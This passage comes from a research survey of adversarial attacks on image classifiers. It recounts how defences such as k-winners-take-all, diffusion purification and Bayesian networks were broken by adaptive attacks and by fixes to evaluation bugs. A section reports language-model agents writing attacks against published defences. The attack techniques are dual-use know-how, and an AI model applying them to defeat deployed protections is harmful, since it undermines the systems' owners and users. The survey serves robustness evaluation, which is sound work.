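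A defence can also make gradients useless on purpose. In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the slightest change in the input can make the output jump. The designers assumed that an attack without good gradients would be weak, and tested mainly by transferring examples from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training alone would have given.

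The designers had sometimes overlooked clear signs that their test results were wrong. One detector of attacks on speech recognition compares the transcript of a whole recording with the transcript of its first part. Its designers reported that even an attacker with no limit on distortion often failed to fool it. That cannot be right, because such an attacker could simply replace the recording. A later attack always succeeded, with hardly more distortion than was needed against the undefended system.

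### Copying an ordinary picture's logits

One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd* (2019), directly tests whether confidence can serve as a warning sign. It proposed a detector that adds noise to an input and measures how far the logits move. The detector's designers expected attacked pictures to be less stable than ordinary ones, and reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Standard attacks do leave traces of this kind. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops next to the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the answer. PGD keeps going and ends with abnormally high confidence. The detector catches both, but nothing obliges an attacker to stop at either extreme. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture xₜ of another class and minimised

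‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z denotes the logits. The altered picture x′ then gives almost the same logits as a real picture of the wrong class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the results. With averaging over the noise as well, it flagged none, fewer than it would flag among ordinary pictures.

Softmax confidence, predictive entropy and every other uncertainty score that depends only on the logits must be the same for two inputs with the same logits. If an attacker can copy the logits of a typical, confidently classified picture, no threshold on such a score can tell the attacker's input from that picture. However, Tramèr and colleagues note that matching logits in this way is hard on adversarially trained networks, and they left open how well the detector would work on one.

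### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If even well-meaning researchers test their defences badly, a fixed attack with nothing to adjust should at least prevent the worst errors. That was the purpose of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four components:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have increased the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far.
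- **APGD with a different loss.** The second version uses the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the largest loss within the budget.
- **Square Attack.** It makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

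The basic form of the new loss, for a true class y, is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, it is −2/3. For logits of 400, 200 and 100, such as a distilled network might produce, it is still −2/3, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy would have vanished. On the CIFAR-10 network that fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, the cross-entropy version of APGD left accuracy at 89.5%, while the DLR version and FAB each brought it to zero.

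An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Results for one k-winners-take-all network show why the variety matters. FAB left its accuracy at the clean level of 79.3%, while the two versions of APGD reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and the four together to 18.5%.

RobustBench standardised the datasets, budgets and attack, so that robust accuracies from different papers became comparable. A separate version of AutoAttack for randomised defences runs only the two APGD attacks and averages each gradient over 20 draws.

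Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it is still used as one. It cut the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.5%, but Tramèr and colleagues had cut it to nearly zero. Talluri describes a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. This later attack handles cases in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a poor direction. Anyone can design a fragile defence that stops a particular known attack, so a good score against a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence once designers know which attacks it includes.

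### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps, revived the idea behind PixelDefend. DiffPure (2022) adds enough noise to an input to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise before classification. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 71.3% under the randomised AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255. Taken at face value, that is close to the adversarial-training record.

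According to Talluri, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues showed that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses under correct testing, and a second group confirmed this independently. Earlier tests had used faulty gradients through the chain of denoising steps and had purified each attacked picture only once. If the defence gets an attacked picture wrong on one random draw in ten, a single trial will usually score it as robust, but an attacker who can submit the picture ten times has a 65% chance of success. Taking a majority vote over several purifications was not enough to make the method robust.

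### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that copies an image at several resolutions, adds noise to each copy, and feeds them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of class scores (logits), which a rule called CrossMax combines. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score from that class's scores, and takes the third-highest result for each class, so that no single layer can determine the answer.

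The reported accuracy under attack was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The researchers also started with a blank picture and changed it until the network classified it as a cat, and the result looked somewhat like a cat. This often happens with robust networks, and it suggested that the gradients were working properly.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original attack itself. They altered the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found it only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim about the defence. They then trained the defence with the released code and attacked it at 8/255, adding one measure at a time:

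| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Also averaging over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Also a better loss and more averaging | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. The figures come from only 100 test pictures, but the drop is far too large for the small sample to explain. The attack improved most when it left out CrossMax, which had been masking the gradient. So gradients that look meaningful to a person are not proof of robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, also had such gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%.

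### Errors in the code

Some defences appear robust because of how they were programmed. One of the thirteen that Tramèr tested uses error-correcting codes, a technique from telecommunications. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, a separate network predicts each digit, and the defence chooses the class with the nearest codeword. The program applied a squashing function to each output, then a logarithm, then the softmax, and the attack's loss added another logarithm. These steps would have been harmless in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors ruined the gradient. The attack lowered accuracy from 57% to below 5% after Tramèr removed the superfluous steps, improved the loss and allowed repeated attempts.

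The published results showed almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which was a warning sign because a budget that large is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square. The designers had cited the graph of these results as evidence against masking.

Another detector counts how many PGD steps it takes to change the network's answer, as a measure of distance from the decision boundary. Its code omitted the sign function that PGD normally applies to the gradient, so the length of each step depended on the network's confidence. The omission could have been a mistake, but the designers told Tramèr and colleagues that it was intentional. An attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without triggering the detector once.

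Attackers make mistakes too. In the first version of their reply to "Ensemble everything everywhere", Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's budget from the previous one's output, which let the perturbations grow far beyond 8/255. After Fort found the bug, they corrected it and revised their claims. They now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program. Talluri also cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers, the tools that prove robustness mathematically.

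The next table lists the main failures. The accuracy before is measured under the weaker attack, usually the designers' own. Unless noted otherwise, the tests used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Year | Why the first test misled | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | Encoding has no useful gradient | 80% | 30% |
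| Image quilting and pixel dropping (ImageNet, L2 budget) | 2018 | No useful gradient, and random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2018 | Attack covered too few random patterns | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | Gradient vanished in a long computation | 46% | 9% |
| Diverse ensemble (budget 0.01) | 2019 | Attack stopped too early | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2019 | Rounding errors in the code | 57% | Below 5% |
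| ME-Net | 2019 | Attack did not average over randomness | 35% | 15% |
| *The Odds are Odd* (detection rate) | 2019 | Attacks left abnormal logits | 71.4% | 0% |
| Parametric noise injection (100 ImageNet classes, 4/255) | 2019 | Attack did not average over randomness | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | Deliberately jagged output | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | Attack averaged failed perturbations | 57% | 43.9% |
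| One detector per class (5% false alarms) | 2020 | Attack maximised the wrong quantity | 30% | 11% |
| Diffusion purification | 2022 | Faulty gradients, too few random draws | 71.3% | Collapsed |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | 2024 | CrossMax and noise masked the gradient | 61.8% | 11% |

The list over-represents failed defences, because researchers choose to attack defences that look vulnerable or make striking claims. Even so, Zhang and colleagues could not name any empirical defence outside adversarial training that had survived. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews much of the same history and finds no defence that is scalable, provable and also robust in practice against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both text and images.

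### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. They were thinking of fixed programs like AutoAttack. A language-model agent can read a defence's code, form a hypothesis about its weak point, write an attack and try again when it fails. Zhang and colleagues write that breaking a defence now mostly means applying known techniques rigorously until something works, and such an agent seems suited to that task.

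AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well AI agents break defences. Some of its tasks use simplified defences in the style of a hacking competition, and others use the real code of published defences. Talluri reports that the best agent on the simplified tasks broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real ones, while a stronger language model broke 54% and 21%. Real research code is harder to attack because it comes with old libraries, odd dependencies and undocumented choices. Since the two agents' ranking reversed on real code, success on simplified defences is a poor guide to the threat.

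These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Coding agents have improved so much since then that 21% probably understates what they could do at the end of 2026. For a deployer, this changes how much work an attack takes more than what kind of attack to expect. Breaking most of the defences in the table took a handful of specialists days or weeks. An unusual design used to have some protection because nobody had studied it, but that protection is disappearing as agents take on the work. Designers can also now run the same agents against a new defence before publishing it.

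### A claim from 2026

OPL, a network by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, is a good case to apply all this to. It replaces ordinary units with small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment, and it starts each vector in a random position. Before learning to classify, it learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. It uses neither adversarial training nor purification. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 86.8% and its reported robust accuracy at 8/255 is 76.6%. The robust figure is higher than the 75.3% first reported for MeanSparse and the 73.7% of the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which took more than three hundred times as much computation to train.

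Habibi and colleagues tested OPL more thoroughly than many of the designers above tested their defences:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack for randomised defences, 20 draws per gradient | 76.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 draws per gradient | 76.1% |
| Square Attack | 81.8% |
| Examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.6% |

Two of these results are reassuring. Square Attack does worse than the gradient attacks, as it should if gradients are informative, and accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps. But the transferred examples, made for a different network without any knowledge of OPL, fool OPL more often than the white-box attacks do, which is one of the five warning signs. They also show that OPL's robust accuracy is at most 70.6%, below the 73.7% for adversarial training. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower OPL's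 figure further.

All of these are general-purpose attacks, and none was designed around the rotating vectors. Diffusion purification scored 71.3% against the first of these attacks before its accuracy collapsed. An adaptive attacker might replace the vectors' updates with something smoother on the backward pass, attack a copy with fixed starting positions and transfer the result, or average over hundreds of draws instead of 20. Zhang and colleagues planted an adversarial example near every input and checked whether the attack found it. The same check would show whether the existing attacks work on this network at all.

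When the vectors have four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rises to 92% and robust accuracy drops to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional vectors hold each other in place too tightly for a perturbation to move them. The two-dimensional version may also merely have worse gradients. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an attack built for that version.

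## The Bayesian case for robustness and its re-examination, 2017 to 2026

Monte Carlo dropout held up better than the other detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2017, and it is only a crude approximation to a Bayesian neural network. Several researchers therefore hoped that more accurate Bayesian methods would succeed where dropout had failed. Their argument has three steps:

1. An attack moves an input away from the training data.
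2. Networks drawn from the posterior agree near the training data but not elsewhere, so epistemic uncertainty at the attacked input is high.
3. The average of their predictions therefore has low confidence there.

If this is right, a system can catch attacks by abstaining whenever its uncertainty is high. Some researchers went further and expected the averaged prediction to stay correct under attack, reasoning that one perturbation was unlikely to fool every network in the posterior. Both ideas were called the "inherent" robustness of Bayesian networks, although evidence for one does not support the other.

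Smith and Gal pointed out that the argument requires no assumptions about how the attacker works. Unlike adversarial training, a good uncertainty estimate would ideally protect against every attack as a side effect.

### A theorem about ideal networks

In 2018, Gal and Smith turned the argument into a theorem. It concerns a two-class classifier that outputs p, the probability of one class. The model is confident if p is above 1 − t or below t, where t is a tolerance such as 0.1. Gal and Smith count two things as adversarial examples, and they exclude errors made with low confidence. The first is an input far from the training data, such as a meaningless pattern, that the model classifies confidently. The second is a small perturbation that changes the model's answer from one class to the other, with the model confident both before and after.

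The theorem has two conditions:

- **The right invariances.** The model gives every training input its correct label with probability 1. It does the same for every transformed version that should keep the label, such as a digit shifted sideways.
- **Low confidence far from the data.** Outside small neighbourhoods of these inputs, the mutual information between the label and the weights exceeds H(t), the entropy of a prediction with probabilities t and 1 − t. For t = 0.1, H(t) is 0.47 bits.

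The proof is short:

1. The model's output is continuous. Each training input, and each transformed version of it, therefore has a ball around it in which the model stays confident of the correct class.
2. Outside all the balls, the mutual information exceeds H(t). The total predictive entropy is never smaller than the mutual information, so it exceeds H(t) too, and p must lie between t and 1 − t.
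3. Every possible input is either inside some ball or outside them all. The model therefore answers correctly or without confidence.

The conditions include most of what a defender wants, and Gal and Smith say they have not proved that any network meets them. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls. If they are smaller than the perturbation budget, an attacker can push an input out of its ball and make the model abstain.

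### Two concentric spheres

An artificial dataset shows why both conditions are needed. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point belongs to, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

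They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), projecting each step back onto the sphere so that every attacked point was as typical of the data as any other. The attack still found errors, so the claim that attacks move inputs off the data distribution is false for this network. The errors were on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

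Geometry explains much of this. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a small patch of errors comes near most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23.

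They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are rotated coordinates. This network classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 coefficients were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on random points, because the errors in the coefficients cancel in the sum for a typical point. An attacker can cause a misclassification by moving a point along a direction whose coefficient is outside the range. With 50 million training points, all the coefficients were within the range and the adversarial examples disappeared.

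Gal and Smith used the spheres to work out what each of their conditions contributes. The useful invariance here is rotation, because only a point's distance from the centre matters. A model with this invariance can learn the whole task from one point on each sphere. Their conclusions for ideal versions of four models are:

| Model | Adversarial examples on the spheres | Confident answers far from both spheres | Ordinary points it classifies confidently |
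|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | Nearly all |
| Rotation-invariant network | None | Possible | All |
| Bayesian network without the invariance | None | None | Few beyond its training points |
| Rotation-invariant Bayesian network | None | None | All |

The network needs the invariance because a Bayesian network without it is safe only by rejecting almost every input. It also needs to be Bayesian, because otherwise nothing lowers its confidence on points absent from its training data.

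Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested this on a model small enough for nearly exact Bayesian inference, a logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates. They trained it on only 1,000 points and searched the spheres for its worst error:

| Method | Average confidence in the correct class, ordinary points | Probability of the wrong class at the worst point found |
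|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Ensemble trained on random resamples of the data | 100.0% | 96.1% |
| Samples from the posterior | 97.6% | 55.8% |
| Samples from the posterior, with a prior suited to spheres | 100.0% | 34.1% |

With posterior sampling alone, the attack still succeeded, but the model's confidence was so low that a threshold would catch the error. When the prior also encoded the symmetry of the problem, the model got even the worst point right. The resampled ensemble shows that disagreement between members does not always reveal an attack. Nearly all its members had learned the same mistake, and points that fooled one such ensemble also fooled another trained in the same way.

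### How far real networks are from the conditions

Nobody can list every transformation that leaves a photograph's label unchanged, but Gal and Smith argued that networks which do well on new test images must have captured enough of these invariances. In support, they showed that a model with zero expected error is invariant almost everywhere. That still allows rare exceptions, which attackers look for. The spheres network made no errors on 20 million test points and was still vulnerable.

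For the second condition, Gal and Smith compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful approximation to the posterior. They used a generative model to build a dataset of artificial digits, so that they could calculate each image's probability. Uncertainty from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was closely related to this probability, rising as images became less probable. Perturbations made against an ordinary network also lowered the images' probability. The first two steps of the Bayesian argument therefore seemed to hold on this dataset.

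They also attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, which resembles PGD but carries over part of each step's direction to the next. At a budget of 0.2, the attack changed the predicted label of 97% of images on the ordinary network and 32% on the Bayesian one. Random noise of the same size changed 23% on the Bayesian network. The test was not strong, because they drew a single fresh network for each gradient calculation instead of averaging over many. Much of what the attacker followed was therefore noise, which momentum only partly smooths out.

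Dropout did worse. Its uncertainty had "holes", regions far from any digit where the network was confident about unrecognisable images. Gal and Smith found such images without using gradients, by searching a two-dimensional map of possible images for distant points with low uncertainty. The network was more than 90% confident about roughly three quarters of 15 images made this way. Combining several dropout networks covered some of the holes, but attacks on MNIST at a budget of 0.175 still changed the answer of a group of four on 79% of images, compared with 91% for a single network.

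### Why the attacker's gradient might vanish

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, offered a different explanation of why Bayesian networks might resist attack. It concerns the gradient that an attacker follows, not the model's confidence. They considered networks with unlimited width and unlimited training data, where the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all inputs:

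1. Each network fits the data perfectly, so its loss is zero all along the surface. Any gradient must therefore point straight off the surface.
2. For each network with such a gradient, another exists that gives the same answers on the surface but has the opposite gradient. The data say nothing about what happens off the surface, so they cannot rule it out.
3. If the prior favours neither network, the posterior gives both the same weight.
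4. The opposite gradients cancel, and the expected gradient is zero:

E[∇ₓ L(x, w)] = 0, averaged over weights w from the posterior

An invented example with two networks shows what this does and does not achieve. Suppose x₂ is zero for all the data, and for some input the networks' log-odds for the correct class are 4 + 100x₂ and 4 − 100x₂. At x₂ = 0, both networks give the correct class a probability of 98%, and their gradients cancel exactly. If an attacker changes x₂ to 0.1 anyway, the log-odds become 14 and −6. The networks then give the correct class probabilities of nearly 100% and nearly 0%, so the average drops to about 50%.

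A zero gradient therefore gives the attacker no direction to follow, but the prediction can still be unstable. The example also shows the appeal of Bayesian averaging. With two balanced networks, the average probability of the correct class never falls below 50%, so the attacker can make the prediction uncertain but not confidently wrong. This protection depends on the balance. If nine networks in ten have the slope −100, the gradient no longer vanishes, and the same change lowers the average probability of the correct class to only 10%.

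Step 2 shows that an opposite network exists, which is weaker than showing that the whole posterior balances. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, call the earlier conclusion a conjecture and give a proof. The proof relies on an infinitely wide Bayesian network becoming a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose gradients are easy to handle. It adds the assumption that the data lie on a flat subspace, which is implausible for photographs.

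Both results describe the gradient at points on the data surface, but PGD usually starts from a random point nearby, and some attacks use no gradients. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that real networks never reach the infinite case and that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it.

### The supporting experiments

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) reported the earliest of these experiments in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*. They trained four kinds of approximate Bayesian network on MNIST and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Accuracy fell quickly, so the averaged predictions were not robust, but uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack. Uncertainty rose similarly when they added random noise. They concluded that the networks detected both as departures from the data, but a one-step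 attack is a poor basis for that conclusion.

Smith and Gal used stronger attacks and larger images, photographs of cats and dogs. They argued that mutual information should work better than total entropy, because an ambiguous image has high entropy without being suspicious. On MNIST they compared two ways of combining digits. A realistic in-between digit had high entropy but low mutual information, while an overlay of two digits, which resembles nothing in the data, was high in both.

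On the photographs, mutual information from dropout gave an area under the curve of about 0.66 to 0.73 for detecting iterative attacks, where guessing gives 0.5. Total entropy scored below 0.1, because the same network was nearly always more certain about attacked images than ordinary ones. Smith and Gal did not consider dropout a convincing defence. They blamed its crude approximation to the posterior and expected better inference to help.

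Carbone and colleagues tested networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with variational inference on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes. They attacked 500 images with a budget of 0.1 and compared the results with random changes of the same size:

| Network | Accuracy under random changes | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
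| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They took this to confirm that vanishing gradients had disabled the attacks. The results also show two of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed in 2018. Random changes lowered accuracy more than gradient attacks in three of the four cases, and the one-step attack lowered it more than PGD in three. Random changes within the same budget reduced accuracy to 85.0%, so the 97.0% could not have been the network's robust accuracy.

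### The errors that Feng and colleagues found

In 2024, Feng and colleagues examined every paper they knew of that claimed Bayesian neural networks were robust, had public code and had not already been refuted. They found four, and the claims in all four depended on mistakes in the code.

The code for all four papers applied softmax twice. An ordinary network passes logits to the attack software, which applies softmax itself. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so it applies softmax first, and the software then applies it again. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23% and one of 0% into about 9%. The attacker's loss therefore hardly varies between success and failure, which weakens the attack.

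Carbone and colleagues, and later Bortolussi and colleagues, also averaged in the wrong order. Their attack took the gradient of each network's loss and averaged the gradients. The model's answer comes from the average prediction, so the attack should take the gradient of that prediction's loss. Rawat and colleagues had already worked out the difference. If pᵢ is network i's probability for the true class and Lᵢ its loss, the correct gradient is

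Σᵢ pᵢ ∇Lᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

If one two-class network gives the true class a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%, the attack has already fooled the second. The gradient of each network's loss is proportional to 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the true class. A plain average of the gradients therefore gives the fooled network 99 times as much influence as the other, which wastes most of the attack's effort. The correct formula gives the two networks equal influence.

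The same code also had a numerical overflow problem. The networks' logits were so large that the gradient came out as exactly zero for many images, as it had with defensive distillation. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while building the attack, then tested the finished images on the unmodified network.

With these corrections, PGD reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network on MNIST to 2.19%, compared with the 97.0% originally reported. For variational inference, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Some of the drop must come from the larger attack budget, which was the more usual 0.3 rather than Carbone's 0.1. But Feng and colleagues also tested smaller budgets on their own networks and found no clear advantage for Bayesian networks there either.

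The code for Smith and Gal's photographs had two further problems. One involved batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. During training it uses the averages of the current batch of images, and afterwards it should use stored averages. Smith and Gal left it in training mode and ran ordinary, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. Each group was therefore rescaled with its own averages, which could reveal the group an image came from.

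The other problem affected the noisy images that the detector was supposed to accept. Pixel values in this code ran up to 255, but a faulty line capped those of the noisy images at 1. The images became almost identical and had very low uncertainty, which made the detector look better than it was. After the corrections, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy. A stronger attack, which started from images that fooled the network with dropout switched off, reduced accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

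The fourth paper, from 2021, added a penalty during training to make Bayesian networks more robust. Its test attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average over networks, and used steps many thousands of times larger than the budget. The networks were not very robust even in the original test. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, their accuracy under PGD was 3.6%, and it fell to 0.04% in the corrected test.

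### New tests of accuracy and detection

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks, so their case did not rest only on mistakes in other people's work. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, standard variational inference and a newer variational method that approximates the posterior over functions instead of weights. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack ran for 40 steps and averaged the predictions of ten sampled networks at each step.

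Averaging predictions over the posterior did not stop attacks from changing the predicted label. On MNIST, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6% under attack, while that of an ordinary network of the same design fell to 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian networks scored between 4.2% and 5.3% under attack, and the ordinary network scored 4.7%.

To measure detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images and ranked them by total entropy. They rejected the most uncertain 1%, then 2%, and so on up to 99%, calculating accuracy on the remaining images each time. The mean of these accuracies is the average selective accuracy. Suppose a mixture has 50 ordinary images that the model gets right and 50 attacked images that it gets wrong. Rejecting 20 attacked images raises accuracy from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80), while rejecting 20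 ordinary images lowers it to 37.5% (30 of 80).

Rejecting images at random gives an average score of 50%. Feng and colleagues put the best possible score at 87.5% and the worst at 12.5%, but they assumed that accuracy changes linearly between its end points. It actually follows a curve, because each rejection reduces the number of images over which accuracy is calculated, and the correct limits are close to 85% and 15%.

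Their attack on the detector, PGD+, has two stages. The first 40 steps raise the loss until the label changes. The next 40 start from the result and lower the model's uncertainty, while staying within the budget around the original image. This worked better than spending all 80 steps on the label, and better than pursuing both aims at once. The average selective accuracies were:

| Dataset and method | PGD | PGD+ |
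|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, standard variational | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space variational | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard variational | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space variational | 30.9% | 24.2% |
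| CIFAR-10, dropout | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard variational | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Most of these scores are far below 50%, so a system that rejected the most uncertain images would do worse than one that rejected images at random, because it would discard ordinary images and keep attacked ones. The PGD column is more damaging to the Bayesian argument because that attack was designed only to change the label, not to avoid detection, and it still made most images look more certain than ordinary ones. By contrast, the one-step attack left scores between 62% and 89%, which helps explain why Rawat and colleagues had been optimistic.

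Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2% on MNIST, above the 50% of random rejection, so its uncertainty still contained some information about which images were attacked. This is an exception to Feng and colleagues' statement that all the methods failed and came close to the minimum. On Fashion-MNIST it scored below 50%, but still well above the other methods.

This result has two plausible explanations. Better inference may give better uncertainty, as Gal and Smith predicted, with fewer holes for an attack to exploit. Or the attack may have been less effective against this network, since Feng and colleagues used ten sampled networks per step throughout and did not tune the attack for each method. Only a stronger attack could distinguish between these explanations. Even if the 60.2% figure holds up, it is less than a third of the way from random rejection to perfect detection. It also comes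 from a network with about 100,000 weights on the easiest of the three datasets.

Bayesian networks are also often used to recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of house numbers given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues perturbed only the unfamiliar images, to make the network more certain about them. On CIFAR-10, average selective accuracy fell from about 79% to 15%, the lowest possible value. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again did best on the two simpler datasets, but its selective accuracy also fell below 50%.

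### What the critique leaves standing

Feng and colleagues say that they do not dispute Carbone's mathematics, only the claim that the experiments supported it. Their results also do not contradict Gal and Smith's theorem, which describes networks that nobody has built. Bekasov and Murray's results on the spheres remain valid too. They are still the clearest evidence that accurate inference and the right prior can work together, but they concern a logistic regression whose symmetry the researchers knew in advance.

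The theorems offer little reassurance about real networks, because the approximations seem to fail where robustness depends on them. A sample of ten or a hundred networks clustered around one solution lacks the balance that an average over the whole posterior may have. Even if uncertainty is high almost everywhere off the data, PGD searches for inputs on which the networks give the same wrong answer, and one such input is enough for the attack to succeed.

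It is unclear how much robustness would improve with better inference. Running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a large network requires a supercomputer, so its robustness at that scale remains an open question. Some evidence from Gaussian processes, the infinitely wide limit in Bortolussi's proof, is discouraging. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) attacked a Gaussian process classifier and found that both its confidence and its uncertainty could look normal when its answer was wrong. However, Gaussian process classifiers also need approximations in practice.

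More accurate inference also cannot help when the altered input contains real evidence for the wrong class, as in the factory example or with the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The prior would have to rule out such features, as a prior suited to spheres rules out warped boundaries, but nobody knows how to write down such a prior for photographs.

### Training Bayesian networks against attacks

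A more practical approach is to combine Bayesian averaging with adversarial training. Adv-BNN, an early version from 2018, trained a variational network on attacked images. In a comment the following year, Roland Zimmermann showed that its robustness shrank considerably when the attacker averaged over the random weights. Feng and colleagues add that the remaining robustness may have come from the adversarial training alone. Work from 2022 found that this kind of training can make the sampled networks nearly identical, which defeats the purpose of having a posterior, and proposed a new training objective to keep them different.

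Feng and colleagues also object that these methods are no longer Bayesian. Replacing the training data with attacked versions changes the quantity that variational inference approximates, so the result is not a posterior for the original data. The main reason to interpret disagreement between the networks as epistemic uncertainty is that they come from a posterior. A deployer may not care about this if the network works, but without a posterior, the disagreement has to be tested to see whether it is still a useful measure of uncertainty. The earlier papers had tested only accuracy under attack.

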